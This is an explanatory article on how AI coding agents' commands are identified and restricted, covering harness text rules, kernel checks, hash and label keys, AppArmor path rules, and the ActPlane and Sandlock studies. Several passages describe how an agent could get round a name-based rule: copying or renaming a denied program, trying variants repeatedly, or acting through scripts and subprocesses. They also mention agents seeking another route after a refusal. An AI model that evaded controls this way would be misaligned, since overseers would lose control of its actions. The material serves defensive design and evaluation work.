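# Identifying what an AI agent runs by name, content, or label

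## What does it mean to identify a program before it runs?

Application control is the part of computer security that deals with which programs may run on a machine. Administrators use it to keep out malicious software and unapproved applications. It has to recognise a program before the program starts, and can do so by the program's name and location, its contents, a security label that the operating system keeps with it, or its publisher's signature. These are stand-ins for the program's behaviour, which is what the administrator cares about, and they can change while the behaviour stays the same.

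This old problem now also arises with AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing commands and using tools, with little or no human approval of each step. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The harness is the software around the model that passes its commands to the computer and may check them first. An identity rule permits or forbids a program based on a mark that identifies it, and that mark is called the rule's key.

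### From a command to a running program

Suppose a user asks an agent to download a data file, and the machine has a download program called `fetch`. The program and all its details below are invented, but the steps from the request to the running program are the usual ones on Linux.

The model cannot start a program itself, so a run begins as text. In the loop that Pirch and colleagues describe, the harness keeps a list of messages, which opens with its own instructions and the user's request, and gives the list to the model. If the model's structured reply contains a tool call, the harness extracts the call and its arguments, runs the tool, and appends the output to the list before the model's next turn. Here the tool is a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the argument is the line `fetch data.csv`.

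The harness can make the first check by comparing that line with its own rules before passing it on. Claude Code, for instance, applies deny rules first, then rules that prompt the user, then allow rules. At this stage the harness can examine only a word that will probably lead to a file, not the file itself. Written guidance to the model ("do not download anything") works only through the model, so it is not a checkpoint in the same sense, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text in the same list can override it.

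Next the shell has to work out what the word refers to. GNU's *Command Search and Execution* describes how Bash, a common shell, does this. If the name contains no slash, Bash first looks for a function, a set of commands that someone has defined under that name. Then it checks its builtins, the commands that Bash carries out itself. If it finds neither, it searches a list of directories, the PATH, for an executable file with that name. If the name contains a slash, Bash skips the search and goes straight to the file. So `fetch` might refer to a function, a builtin or any of several files, depending on how someone has set up the shell. A rule about program files can't apply to a builtin, because a builtin has no separate program file. In the example, Bash finds `/usr/local/bin/fetch`.

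The shell now creates a child process, which sends a request called execve to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files and processes. The request includes the program's path, its arguments and some settings. The kernel loads the new program into the process that made the request, and the process keeps its number. Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* (2026), the reference page for the call, therefore describes as highly misleading the common description of execve as starting a new process.

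Before the program loads, the kernel finds the file and applies its own checks. The oldest of these are the permission bits, which record whether the file's owner, its group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. They are too coarse to distinguish a user from an agent running under that user's account, so if the user may execute `fetch`, the agent may too.

The kernel's developers built in points for finer checks. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, describes a framework that calls "hook functions at critical points in the kernel code" and lets security modules keep their own data about processes and files. The framework grew out of the US National Security Agency's presentation in March 2001 of SELinux, a system of label rules, and entered the mainstream kernel in December 2003. It adds no protection by itself. A module such as SELinux, or AppArmor, which relies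 largely on paths, supplies the rules, and the kernel consults the module at each hook. By the time an execve request reaches such a hook, the kernel has determined which file it refers to, so the check applies to that file rather than to the text of the request.

Agents often run under both kinds of check. OpenAI's coding agent *Codex* combines an approval policy with a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Claude Code has a similar division. The University of Vermont tells its staff that the permission rules operate inside the Claude Code process before a tool runs, while the kernel enforces the sandbox on shell commands and every process they start.

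### What a file is, apart from its name

Linux keeps a file separate from its name, although people tend to think of the name as part of the file. Much of how identity rules behave follows from this separation.

A path is a route to a file. According to Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel starts from the root directory if the path begins with a slash, and otherwise from the process's working directory. It then looks up one component at a time. For `/usr/local/bin/fetch`, it finds `usr`, looks inside that for `local`, and so on. A component may be a symbolic link, a small file that contains another path, and the kernel will follow up to 40 of these in a single lookup. An administrator can also mount a different filesystem (a self-contained store of files, such as a disk) over a directory, after which the same path leads into the new filesystem. And a process can have its own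 root directory or set of mounts, as processes in containers do, so two processes can use the same path and reach different files.

The route ends at the inode, the file's own record. Linux man-pages' *inode(7)* lists what it contains: the owner and group, the permission bits, the size, several timestamps, a count of the file's names, and a number that is unique within the filesystem. The list does not include the names themselves, which are stored in directories, where each entry connects a name to an inode.

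One inode can have several names, each of which is a hard link. According to the Linux man-pages' *link(2)*, when a hard link is created, the existing name and the new one refer to the same file, and "it is impossible to tell which name was the 'original'". Hard links cannot cross filesystems, because inode numbers are unique only within a single filesystem.

A file can also carry extended attributes, which are name-value pairs that the filesystem stores with the inode, outside the file's contents. These attributes can hold security labels, such as the one SELinux keeps in `security.selinux`. According to Linux man-pages' *xattr(7)*, the security module's policy governs who may read or change security attributes. If no module is loaded, every process can read them, but only a process with a powerful administrative privilege can write them.

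A system can also identify a program by its contents, using a cryptographic hash, which is a short, fixed-length value calculated from all of the program's bytes. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing even one byte gives a different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice produce two different files with the same hash. The hash doesn't depend on the file's name, owner or label.

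### Keys, lists and two ways to be wrong

An identity rule obtains a key k(f) from a file f and looks it up in a list L. If L is an allowlist, f may run only when k(f) is in L; if L is a denylist, only when k(f) is not in L. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) uses the older words whitelist and blacklist. It also distinguishes enforcement from audit mode, in which the software logs a program that is not on the list but lets it run.

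A hash depends only on the file, as does a label once somebody has set it, but a path also depends on how the file is reached. A file with two hard links has two paths, and the result of a path rule depends on which one it compares. For a path rule, k(f) therefore means the path by which the kernel reached f that time.

A rule of this kind can miss a program it was written for because the key has changed (a missed match), or match a different program that has the same key (a false match). File size, which Sedgewick and colleagues include among the possible attributes, can cause both errors. If a denylist identifies `fetch` by its size of 48,200 bytes, it will miss a new release that is 12 bytes longer and block a harmless text editor that happens to be exactly 48,200 bytes long. Sedgewick and colleagues add that an attacker can deliberately build a malicious file to the same length as a benign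 one. They advise using a signature or a hash instead of size wherever feasible.

These terms describe errors in recognising a program, whereas the same guide uses "false positive" and "false negative" for outcomes. A false positive means the control stops authorised software, and a false negative means it lets malware through. A missed match can lead to either, since it stops a program that should run if the list is an allowlist and lets a forbidden one start if it is a denylist. Separating the recognition error from its outcome makes it possible to compare keys before deciding which kind of list to put them in.

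Both errors presuppose that two files can be "the same program" even though their keys differ. Here, "the same" means that they behave alike. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike (a standard result in the theory of computation), so a rule cannot test for this directly and has to rely on a key.

Three changes leave the behaviour of a program alone:

- A rename gives a file a different name or location. Linux man-pages' *rename(2)* covers both under the one operation, so moving a file to another directory counts as a rename. The inode and the bytes stay as they were. A move to a different filesystem is really a copy followed by a deletion.
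- A copy is a second file with the same bytes and an inode of its own. Its owner is normally the user whose process made it, whoever owned the first file.
- Padding means adding bytes to a program file that leave its behaviour unchanged but change its hash.

The first has a small exception. When Bash runs a program, it passes along the name from the command, and a few programs, though not `fetch`, act differently depending on that name. The best-known is BusyBox, which packs many small utilities into one file.

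Copying, renaming, or padding a program doesn't imply bad intent. Installers copy programs constantly, and developers rename them to keep two versions side by side. A rebuild that stamps a new date into the file changes its contents much as padding does.

For `fetch` as the administrator installed it, the keys are as follows.

| Key | Where the value comes from | Value for `fetch` (invented) |
|---|---|---|
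| Path | The directory entries that lead to the file | `/usr/local/bin/fetch` |
| Hash | A calculation over the file's bytes | `9f2c…e071` (shortened) |
| Label | The extended attribute `security.selinux` | `fetch_exec_t` (shortened) |

An administrator who wants to forbid `fetch` could base a rule on any one of these values. All three rules give the same result as long as nobody changes the file.

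### Why the question is sharper for agents

Strict identification works best on machines that run the same set of programs from one month to the next, such as a firewall appliance in a data centre. Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a Linux module, ignores labels and paths and relies on properties that nobody can alter once they are in place, such as a file's origin on a verified, read-only disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* recommends the module for fixed-function devices, where the owner builds and supplies all the software, and describes general-purpose computing as "a long-way off". One reason is that distributors sign most software packages today but tend not to sign the individual executables inside them.

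An agent usually runs on a general-purpose machine. A coding agent installs tools and compiles new programs as it works. Pirch and colleagues studied open-source assistants that run on a user's own computer and found another source of variety in "skills", which are add-on instructions for particular jobs. Installing a skill can bring in third-party programs, and the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the message list. Because of this variety, nobody can list in advance everything such an agent will run.

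When an execve call fails, it normally returns an error code to the program that made it. A typical server process logs the error and gives up, or tries the identical request again. With an agent, the shell turns the code into a line of text, the harness appends that line to the message list, and the model reads it before choosing the next command. An agent can usually tell a refusal from a typing mistake, because "Permission denied" is a different error from "No such file or directory", and Bash returns exit status 127 when it cannot find a command. But the agent may not learn what caused the refusal, since the Linux man-pages list several causes for the code behind "Permission denied", including a missing execute bit and a filesystem on which an administrator has disabled execution.

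After such a message, an agent may stop and report the problem, or it may look for another way to download the file, as some agents have done in published tests. Human intruders also try other ways, and the designers of these controls had intruders in mind. But an intruder has to get into the server first, while the agent already has a shell with its user's permissions. The agent's second attempt need not be an evasion in the ordinary sense, because a user would often want an assistant to try another tool when the first one fails.

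A small error rate also matters more when an agent keeps trying. A denylist rule that misses one in twenty variants of a forbidden program will very probably block a single attempt. But if an agent tries twenty variants, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent. An agent gains nothing by repeating the same command, and one that learns from each refusal could do better than the formula suggests.

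## How do coding agents check a command by its text?

Most people first encounter an identity rule through a permission prompt. When the agent proposes a command that no rule in the harness covers, the user can approve it once or approve similar commands from then on. The second choice saves a pattern, and the harness compares the text of later commands with it. Such a rule identifies a command by its wording, not by the file it runs.

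### What the patterns match

Claude Code compares a rule for shell commands with the whole command, and an asterisk in the rule stands for any text. Anthropic notes that the pattern `ls *` matches only `ls`, the program that lists the files in a directory, while `ls*` also matches `lsof`, a different program that lists open files. Leaving the space out of an allow rule therefore creates a false match that permits a second program.

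Claude Code generally applies permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly. Before comparing a command with its rules, it splits a line that joins several commands and checks each part. The line runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed, but a deny rule needs to match only one part, even one nested inside another command. Claude Code also strips certain wrappers from the front, such as a program that only sets a time limit on the command after it. Some commands begin by setting environment variables, which are named values that programs can read. An allow rule still matches after a few variables that Anthropic considers safe, while a deny rule still matches after any variable. If Claude Code cannot parse a command completely, it does not treat the command as harmless, and a command of more than 10,000 characters always leads to a prompt.

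Anthropic says a deny rule covers the form in which Claude usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It also warns that patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. Its example is a pattern meant to let a download program reach only one website, which fails because the same request can be written in several ways. Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for limits on files and network access that don't depend on a command's wording.

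According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex uses its rules more narrowly, to control which commands may run outside the sandbox, and they are still experimental. Codex treats a command as a list of words, with the program's name followed by its arguments. A rule matches if the command begins with exactly the words in the rule. It can allow the command, prompt the user or forbid the command, and the strictest outcome applies when several rules match. Whoever writes a rule can add sample commands that should and should not match. Codex tests these when it loads the rule, which catches some mistakes before they do harm.

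A shell can also receive a whole script as one argument. Codex splits the script into separate commands only if it is a simple chain of plain words. Otherwise, it applies the rules to the script as a single shell invocation. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is accurate for allow rules, because permission for one command doesn't extend to a complicated script that contains it. But a rule that forbids a command may not match when the command is inside such a script, so the sandbox matters more there.

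A third coding agent, CodeBuddy Code, uses similar rules in a different order. According to CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*, it checks deny rules first, then allow rules from trusted sources, then runs a safety check for high-risk commands, and only then checks the rules that prompt the user. A matching allow rule can therefore bypass the safety check. If a command matches both an allow rule and a rule that requires a prompt, Claude Code and Codex would ask the user, but CodeBuddy Code would run the command. This makes a slightly too broad allow pattern riskier in CodeBuddy Code. The safety check also runs only in interactive sessions.

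Separate tools that check an agent's tool calls have a similar limit. Prempti, an experimental add-on for Claude Code that appeared in May 2026, applies rules in the format of Falco, a security monitoring project. According to CNCF, the foundation behind Falco, Prempti intercepts tool calls as the agent declares them but does not observe the resulting system calls. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti can check those two commands but not what the program does.

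Text rules are still useful. OpenAI's goals for its own Codex deployment include letting developers move quickly on low-risk actions and making higher-risk actions explicit. Patterns suit that purpose well. They spare the user from approving the same test command repeatedly, and when a pattern fails to recognise a harmless command, the user just gets one more prompt. Problems arise when someone writes a deny rule for a program's name and assumes it bans the program itself.

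### Why a word is a poor name for a program

Checking a command by its text can miss commands it should match and match commands it should not. It misses some because the shell offers many ways to start the same program. A command can give the program's name or its path, use a second name for the same file, or have another program or a script start it. The kernel may load the same file each time, although the texts have little in common. A longer list of patterns covers more of these variations but can never cover all of them, because the shell works out parts of some commands only as it runs them, from values that do not appear in the text.

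False matches come largely from the search path, because Bash runs the first program with the right name that it finds there. Developers rely on this, for example in Python virtual environments, which put a project's own directory at the front of the PATH so that `python` starts the version the project needs. The same command can therefore run different programs in two terminal windows on one machine. Bash also caches the locations of programs it has found, so even a user who knows the order of the directories may be wrong about which copy will run.

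An administrator might examine the copy of the invented download program `fetch` in `/usr/local/bin` and allow commands that begin with `fetch`. If a project has its own `fetch` in a directory that comes earlier in the PATH, the rule permits the project's program, which the administrator has never examined.

When Claude uses one of Claude Code's own file-reading tools to request a file through a symbolic link, Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file at the end of the link. A deny rule applies if either matches, and an allow rule applies only if both do. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved place. Claude Code can do this because it opens the file itself. With a shell command, the shell looks up the file later, so a harness that looked it up first could only predict which file the shell would find.

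Claude Code's default mode prompts the user when a command would change the PATH, but other things can change it too. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that the settings of a project that the user had trusted could change which file a familiar program name led to.

### How much do text rules miss?

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared tool-level checks with checks in the kernel. Many software projects keep an instruction file for coding agents. To learn what developers ask of their agents, the researchers collected these files from 64 popular public repositories in May 2026. They used language models to help divide the files into statements, and human reviewers checked a sample of 100. Of the 2,116 statements, 1,361 were policies, which required, forbade or set a condition on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

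About 17% of those policies concern how the agent reasons or communicates, and 38% concern what it writes inside files. Checks on programs and system events cannot enforce either kind. An operating system could enforce the remaining 607. Most of these depend on a single event, such as "Never push to main directly". The others, 16% of all the policies, depend on a sequence of events, such as running tests before every commit. A pattern cannot express these policies if the harness checks each command separately.

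Developers also tend to leave out the commands and paths that a pattern needs. Among the 1,127 policies that concern file contents or system events, only 26.4% spelled out every command and path. An instruction to run "the full test suite" can't become a rule until somebody finds out which command runs it in that repository. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent should write the rules, since it has already read the project, and that the kernel should enforce them.

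The ActPlane system uses eBPF, a Linux facility for loading small programs into the kernel, to attach checks to events such as starting a program, writing a file or opening a network connection. It marks the agent's process and passes the mark on to the processes the agent starts and the files it writes, so a rule about the agent still applies when the action happens through a chain of several scripts. A rule can block an operation, kill the process that performed it, or only send a notification, and it includes a reason that the harness can pass to the model. The agent cannot weaken rules that were in place before it started, but it can add stricter ones. A Codex agent translated all 607 policies into rules that compiled, for about three cents each.

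For the main test, the researchers chose 38 of these policies from 15 repositories. A Codex agent then wrote five traces for each policy. A trace is a record of coding work, with user prompts, file edits and shell commands. Two comply with the policy but come close to breaking it or appear to break it. The other three break it, one in an open tool call, one in a script that the agent writes first and runs later, and one inside a supporting file that looks harmless from the outside. That makes 190 traces, of which 114 contain a violation. The researchers replayed each trace and let an agent continue for up to five more steps.

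They ran the traces against three systems that work at the level of tool calls. One matches text patterns, as Claude Code and Codex do. Another asks a language model to judge each call. The third, an earlier research system called FIDES, tracks where the data in a call came from. These three detected 34 to 40% of the violations, and ActPlane detected 77.2%. All four did about equally well on violations visible in the tool call itself. ActPlane did better on the scripts, and its lead was largest when the forbidden effect occurred inside a subprocess or behind a harmless-looking entry point, where the other three detected almost nothing.

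The table shows how the traces ended. A violation counts as corrected only if the system detected it and the agent then complied with the policy.

| System | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant traces wrongly disrupted, of 76 | Correct outcomes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| Language model as filter | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane, bare refusal | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
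| ActPlane, with explanation | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

Text patterns left two thirds of the violations uncorrected and disrupted more than a third of the traces in which the agent had done nothing wrong. Broader patterns would presumably have caught more violations but also caused more disruption.

The two ActPlane rows differ only in what the agent learns from a refusal. With a bare error, the kernel checks detected almost as many violations (75.4%), but the agent then complied in only 31.4% of those cases. When it also received the reason, it complied in 97.7%. An explanation can include how to comply, such as by running the tests first, which a bare error leaves out.

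However, ActPlane wrongly disrupted 18 compliant traces when it gave explanations and only one when it didn't. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad. But the version that refused without explaining used the same engine, so broad rules are unlikely to fully explain the difference. Perhaps agents obey a mistaken rule when they get a reason, but find another way to finish their permitted work when they get only an error.

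Explanations don't require a kernel system. In Codex, a rule's author can attach a justification, and OpenAI advises including a recommended alternative when the rule forbids something. Claude Code passes on any comment the user types when declining a command.

Zheng and colleagues also tried ActPlane outside their own test, on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that push an agent toward unsafe actions. Another agent wrote rules for each task from its description alone. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of these, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the unsafe actions it missed were of a kind it was never meant to catch, such as sending an unsafe chat message. Others changed something inside a separate service where ActPlane had no checks. ActPlane caused a small slowdown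 of between 1.9% and 8.4%.

The main figures may not carry over to ordinary use, because a language model wrote the traces and the researchers fixed the mix so that two thirds of the violations took an indirect route. Text patterns will do better than 34 to 40% if real agents mostly break rules in open tool calls, and worse if they take indirect routes more often than in the test. A language model also judged the outcomes, although the researchers agreed with it in every case they reviewed, including 50 chosen at random. A repeat with a different model gave the same ranking of the systems. The researchers also report that detection rose to 94.7% after one revision of the rules, but they revised the rules using the traces that ActPlane had missed, so this figure is weak evidence about new cases.

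ActPlane can follow an action through any number of scripts, but its main limit for identifying programs is that many of its rules still recognise them by name. A rule about commits looks for a program called `git`. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a custom Git client would not match this rule, although other rules could still detect the client's file writes and network connections. Moving the check into the kernel removes the uncertainty about what the shell will do with a command's text, but it doesn't make a program's name a better description of the program.

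### Why arguments are hard to check safely

A rule that stops `git commit` and permits `git status` has to examine the arguments as well as the program. The natural place to do this is the execve request, because by then the shell has finished its work and the words are final. Or nearly final, as Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, explain. (Zheng is also the first author of the ActPlane study.)

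Sandlock is a sandbox for agents' commands that needs no administrator rights. When a decision depends on the details of a request, Sandlock uses a Linux facility that pauses the system call and refers it to a supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox. A request to run a program (execve) contains only the addresses in the process's memory where the arguments are stored. After the supervisor reads the arguments and approves the command, the kernel reads the same addresses again. Between the two reads, another thread of the process, or another process that shares its memory, could change the arguments, and the kernel would then run a command the supervisor hadn't approved. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

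For network connections, Sandlock avoids the second reading. The supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy and makes the connection from it. That solution doesn't suit execve, which has to replace the program inside the process that made the request. Sandlock instead finds the other threads and processes that could alter the memory, freezes them, reads the arguments, and only then lets the request proceed. It also has to register each new process before that process runs any code, since otherwise the new process could alter the memory. If the machine's settings don't permit this kind of freezing, Sandlock refuses the request. In one test, Sandlock created about 1,900 processes a second with the inspection on and roughly 30% more with it off.

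These measures guarantee only that the supervisor and the kernel read the same words. Wang and Zheng describe the inspection as a signal and "not a containment boundary", because hostile code can rename a tool or include its own version of it. They use the signal to decide when to change what the agent can access. An agent needs the network to install packages but often doesn't need it to run tests afterwards. When the test program starts, showing that installation is over, the software that runs the agent can withdraw network access. The kernel and the supervisor then enforce that limit whatever the later programs are called. Sandlock passed all ten checks of its effectiveness, but these covered file access, network destinations and resource limits, not whether it could recognise a program from its arguments.

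Wang and Zheng exclude file paths from this inspection. They leave path rules to Landlock, a Linux security module that applies them inside the kernel, so no supervisor has to read a path from memory that another thread might be changing.

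## How does a rule by file path decide, and what do renaming and copying do to it?

Once the kernel has found the file behind a command, a rule can use that file's location, whatever the agent typed to reach it. The main Linux system that works this way is AppArmor, which its project lists as the default security module on Ubuntu, Debian and Linux Mint. On Windows, AppLocker rules can use a path, a hash or a publisher's signature.

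### From a file to a decision in AppArmor

An AppArmor profile is a piece of text that lists what a program may do. A simplified profile for the invented download program `fetch` might look like this:

```
profile fetch /usr/local/bin/fetch {
  /usr/local/bin/fetch    rm,
  /etc/fetch.conf         r,
  /home/*/Downloads/**    rw,
}
```

The path on the first line determines which program gets the profile. The lines below it are file rules, each with a path and permissions: `r` for reading, `w` for writing and `m` for loading the file into memory as code. A single asterisk matches any characters except a slash, while a double asterisk also matches slashes, so the last rule covers everything below any user's Downloads folder. A real profile would also have to allow network connections and shared libraries.

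Suppose a shell that has no profile starts `fetch`. The kernel looks up the requested path and gets two internal records, one for the file's directory entry and one for the mount through which it reached that entry. *AppArmor Technical Documentation* (Gruenbacher and Arnold, 2007) explains that AppArmor computes the file's path from these records, not from the text of the request. The result is a full path from the root, without symbolic links or shorthand such as `..` for the parent directory. If the shell's working directory is `/usr/local/lib` and the command is `../bin/fetch`, AppArmor still computes the path as `/usr/local/bin/fetch`.

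AppArmor then compares this path with the first lines of the loaded profiles. Several can match, because the paths in those lines may contain wildcards too. A draft AppArmor policy reference gives the example of three profiles, for `/bin/foo`, `/bin/f*` and `/bin/**`. The program `/bin/fat` matches the last two and gets the profile for `/bin/f*`, the more specific pattern. According to the current AppArmor manual, the program does not run if the module cannot choose between the matching profiles. If no profile matches, a program started from an unrestricted shell is unrestricted too.

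Each time a program with a profile opens a file, AppArmor computes that file's path and refuses access unless a rule allows it. A rule that lets the program start another one must also specify whether the new program inherits the current profile, switches to its own or runs without one. An administrator can therefore give the harness a profile that every program the agent starts will inherit. The rules in that profile determine whether the agent may start `fetch`.

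A rule by file path applies to whichever file currently has that path. Gruenbacher and Arnold describe a program that may read `/etc/shadow`, the file in which Linux stores password hashes. An administrator renames the file to `/etc/shadow.old` and puts an edited copy in its place. The program can now read the new file but not the old one. This is the right result for a program that needs the current passwords, but it is less helpful when a rule is meant to recognise a particular program whatever its path.

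### Links, mounts and containers

The kernel follows symbolic links before AppArmor computes the path, so a rule for `fetch` still matches when the program is run through a link called `get`. But a rule for the link's own path never matches. On Gruenbacher and Arnold's system, for example, `/usr/bin/firefox` was a link to a script in `/usr/lib/firefox`, so they had to write the Firefox profile for the script's path.

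Hard links are harder to deal with because AppArmor checks only the name that the command used. The Linux journalist Corbet (2008) points out in *TOMOYO Linux and pathname-based security* that two different policies could therefore apply to one file. AppArmor reduces the problem by requiring a process with a profile to have permission to create a link, and the new name may not carry more permissions than the old one. In the manual's example, a profile lets a program read `/file1` but read and write anything whose path begins with `/link`. The program may not create `/link` as a second name for `/file1`, because it could then write to a file that it may only read. For execution, the rule on the new name must match the rule on the old one exactly. These restrictions don't apply to a process without a profile.

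AppArmor has no comparable check for copies, or even a separate permission for renaming. AppArmor's *Overview*, an unfinished technical document, explains that a move between filesystems is really a copy, in which a process reads one file and writes another, and the kernel has no way to connect the two actions. A rule on renaming would therefore miss many moves, so AppArmor relies on its rules about where a process may read and write.

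A mount can change where a path leads, so in 2007 AppArmor barred every process that had a profile from mounting anything. Today a profile can allow specific mounts, restricting what the process mounts, where, and with which options.

A container has its own set of mounts, called a mount namespace, and AppArmor computes a process's paths from the root of its namespace. An unrelated program at `/usr/local/bin/fetch` inside a container can therefore match a rule written for the host's program at that path. One remedy is to give containers their own profiles. On Ubuntu and Debian, Docker attaches a default profile to each container unless someone overrides it, and the container manager LXD generates a separate profile for each container.

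In 2007 the developers considered this arrangement secure because creating a namespace required a powerful administrative privilege, which a process with a profile was not supposed to have. Linux has since added user namespaces, which let an ordinary process act as administrator inside its own container, and many sandboxes use them. AppArmor can now restrict which programs may create them, partly because they expose more of the kernel to attack.

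Sometimes a file's path can't be computed, for instance when a process receives an open file from a process in another namespace and the file has no path in the recipient's own namespace. AppArmor denies access in such cases. A profile can instead treat the file as if it were attached at the root, but the manual calls this setting unsafe because the file could then be mistaken for a different one that really has that path.

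### Path rules on Windows

According to Microsoft's *Understanding the path rule condition in AppLocker*, a path condition identifies an application by its location on the computer or the network. A rule can name one file or, with an asterisk, a folder and everything below it. AppLocker has its own variables for common folders, such as `%PROGRAMFILES%`, which covers both of the folders where Windows normally keeps installed programs. These resemble Windows environment variables, but only AppLocker interprets them, so a process cannot redirect a rule by changing its own environment variables. A rule must contain the full path, because AppLocker does not enforce rules that use the abbreviated "short names" Windows can give to files.

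Windows stores each AppLocker rule as an access control entry, the kind of record it also uses for file permissions. According to Microsoft's *AppLocker processes and interactions*, each entry contains whether the rule allows or denies, which user or group it applies to, and its condition. An administrator who runs an agent under its own account can therefore write rules that apply only to that account.

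Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules* notes that AppLocker applies its rules for executables to every file in the Windows program format, whatever its extension, because attackers can easily change an extension. If someone renames `fetch.exe` to `fetch.txt`, AppLocker still checks it as a program, but a rule for the exact path of `fetch.exe` no longer matches it.

AppLocker lets all executables run if there are no rules for them. Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker rule behavior* explains that once an administrator creates a rule, only files that a rule explicitly allows can run. Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker Rules* describes the default rules for Windows 8 and Windows Server 2012. They let everyone run programs in the Windows and Program Files folders, and let administrators run anything. The default rules therefore don't restrict an agent with administrator rights.

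Microsoft says path rules are less effective than other kinds of rules at denying a program, because a user, or malware acting as the user, can copy the file to another location and run it there. Under the default rules, a copy of `fetch.exe` in an ordinary user's Documents folder will not run, because no rule allows programs in that folder. But if the administrator has allowed the whole drive and denied only the original path of `fetch.exe`, the copy will run.

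### What happens to `fetch`

The table assumes a Linux machine with a rule for exactly `/usr/local/bin/fetch`. Each row starts from the original installation.

| Change | Path that AppArmor compares | Does the rule match? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename to `/usr/local/bin/get` | `/usr/local/bin/get` | No, a missed match |
| Copy to `/home/ana/fetch` | The path of whichever file runs | Not for the copy |
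| Second name (hard link) `/usr/local/bin/get` | Whichever name the command uses | Not through the new name |
| Symbolic link `/home/ana/get` | `/usr/local/bin/fetch` | Yes |
| A text editor replaces the file at the old path | `/usr/local/bin/fetch` | Yes, a false match |
| Padding added to the file in place | `/usr/local/bin/fetch` | Yes |
| A new release installed in place | `/usr/local/bin/fetch` | Yes |

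AppArmor doesn't compare the file's contents, so the rule still matches after padding or any update to the file.

Copying `fetch` is easier than renaming or replacing it. To rename or replace the file, a process must be able to write to `/usr/local/bin`, which on most machines only administrators can do. To copy it, a process needs only permission to read the file and another directory it can write to, and an agent running under a user's account normally has both. If the original directory is well protected, the agent can therefore cause a missed match with one ordinary command but needs administrative rights to cause a false match.

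The effect of a missed match depends on which profiles the administrator has written. If `fetch` has a profile and the agent doesn't, the copy in `/home/ana` runs without that profile's limits. If the agent has a profile that lists the programs it may start, the copy won't run because its path isn't on the list, even though it is identical to a program the administrator approved. If the agent's profile permits programs in general but denies `/usr/local/bin/fetch`, the copy runs, but it may inherit the agent's profile. A profile that denies network access would then stop the download, even though AppArmor hasn't recognised the program.

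An administrator might try to catch copies with the pattern `/**/fetch`, which matches a file of that name in any directory. The pattern recognises the copy in `/home/ana`, but because it checks only the file name, it also matches every unrelated program called `fetch` and misses the original once someone renames it.

### The case for paths

AppArmor's developers knew these objections well and defended paths in an FAQ they posted to the Linux kernel mailing list in April 2007. SELinux's developers strongly opposed path-based security, arguing that a policy should apply to a file itself or to a label attached to it, not to a name somebody has given it.

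Their main argument was that programs depend on names. The `login` program, for example, expects to find a valid list of user accounts at `/etc/passwd`. If somebody replaces that file, `login` reads the replacement, and a label that stays with the original does little to help. The FAQ therefore presents paths as mainly a way to protect a system's integrity, and labels, which stay with data as it moves, as a good way to protect secrets. It adds that either approach can do both jobs, but each makes a different one easier.

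This argument works well for files that other programs expect at a fixed location. For example, `login` fails if `/etc/passwd` is moved. The argument is weaker for a ban on a program, because an agent that has copied `fetch` to a new location can run it from there just as well.

The FAQ's second argument was that people can read paths. Users already refer to files by path, so they can see what a path rule grants. AppArmor also uses shell wildcards, which administrators already know. This helps security as well as convenience, because an administrator is more likely to notice a mistake in a rule that is easy to read.

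A path rule can also cover files that do not exist yet. AppArmor compares the path at the moment of access, so a rule for a build directory applies to any program that a compiler later puts there. According to the FAQ, SEEdit translated path-based rules into SELinux policies, but these could not apply to future files, and changing one required relabelling the whole filesystem. Covering future files is more useful now than it was in 2007, because coding agents constantly create new programs.

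Matching a path in the kernel is slower than comparing two labels. According to the FAQ, AppArmor's slowdown was a single-digit percentage, and labelling a large filesystem is slow too.

Critics also objected that AppArmor looks up a file and checks its path in separate steps, so someone could rename the file in between. The developers replied that this makes no difference to security, because only the file's name at the time of the check matters, so a rename just after the lookup has the same effect as one just before it. In Gruenbacher and Arnold's example, one process makes `/var/tmp/foo` its working directory, and another renames that directory to `/var/tmp/bar`. When the first process then creates a file called `baz`, AppArmor checks the path `/var/tmp/bar/baz`, although the process never used the name `bar`.

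The reply is partly convincing. In the race that Sandlock has to prevent, the kernel could run a different command from the one the supervisor approved. In AppArmor's case, the lookup has already fixed which file the kernel will use, and only the file's name can still change. If someone deletes the file before the check, access fails as though the file had never been there. But the reply holds only if a file's current name is the right thing to check, which SELinux's developers disputed.

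Some critics suggested recording the path during the lookup instead of reconstructing it afterwards. According to the FAQ, however, a lookup can start at the process's working directory, and the kernel then never passes through the directories above it. AppArmor would also have great difficulty keeping a stored list of paths up to date, because renaming one directory changes the path of every file below it.

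Corbet reports that by April 2008 Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, had declared path-based modules entirely acceptable, so developers could no longer keep one out of the kernel merely because it used paths. Corbet wrote that such approaches appear to be "secure enough" for a number of applications.

### Who can write to the directory

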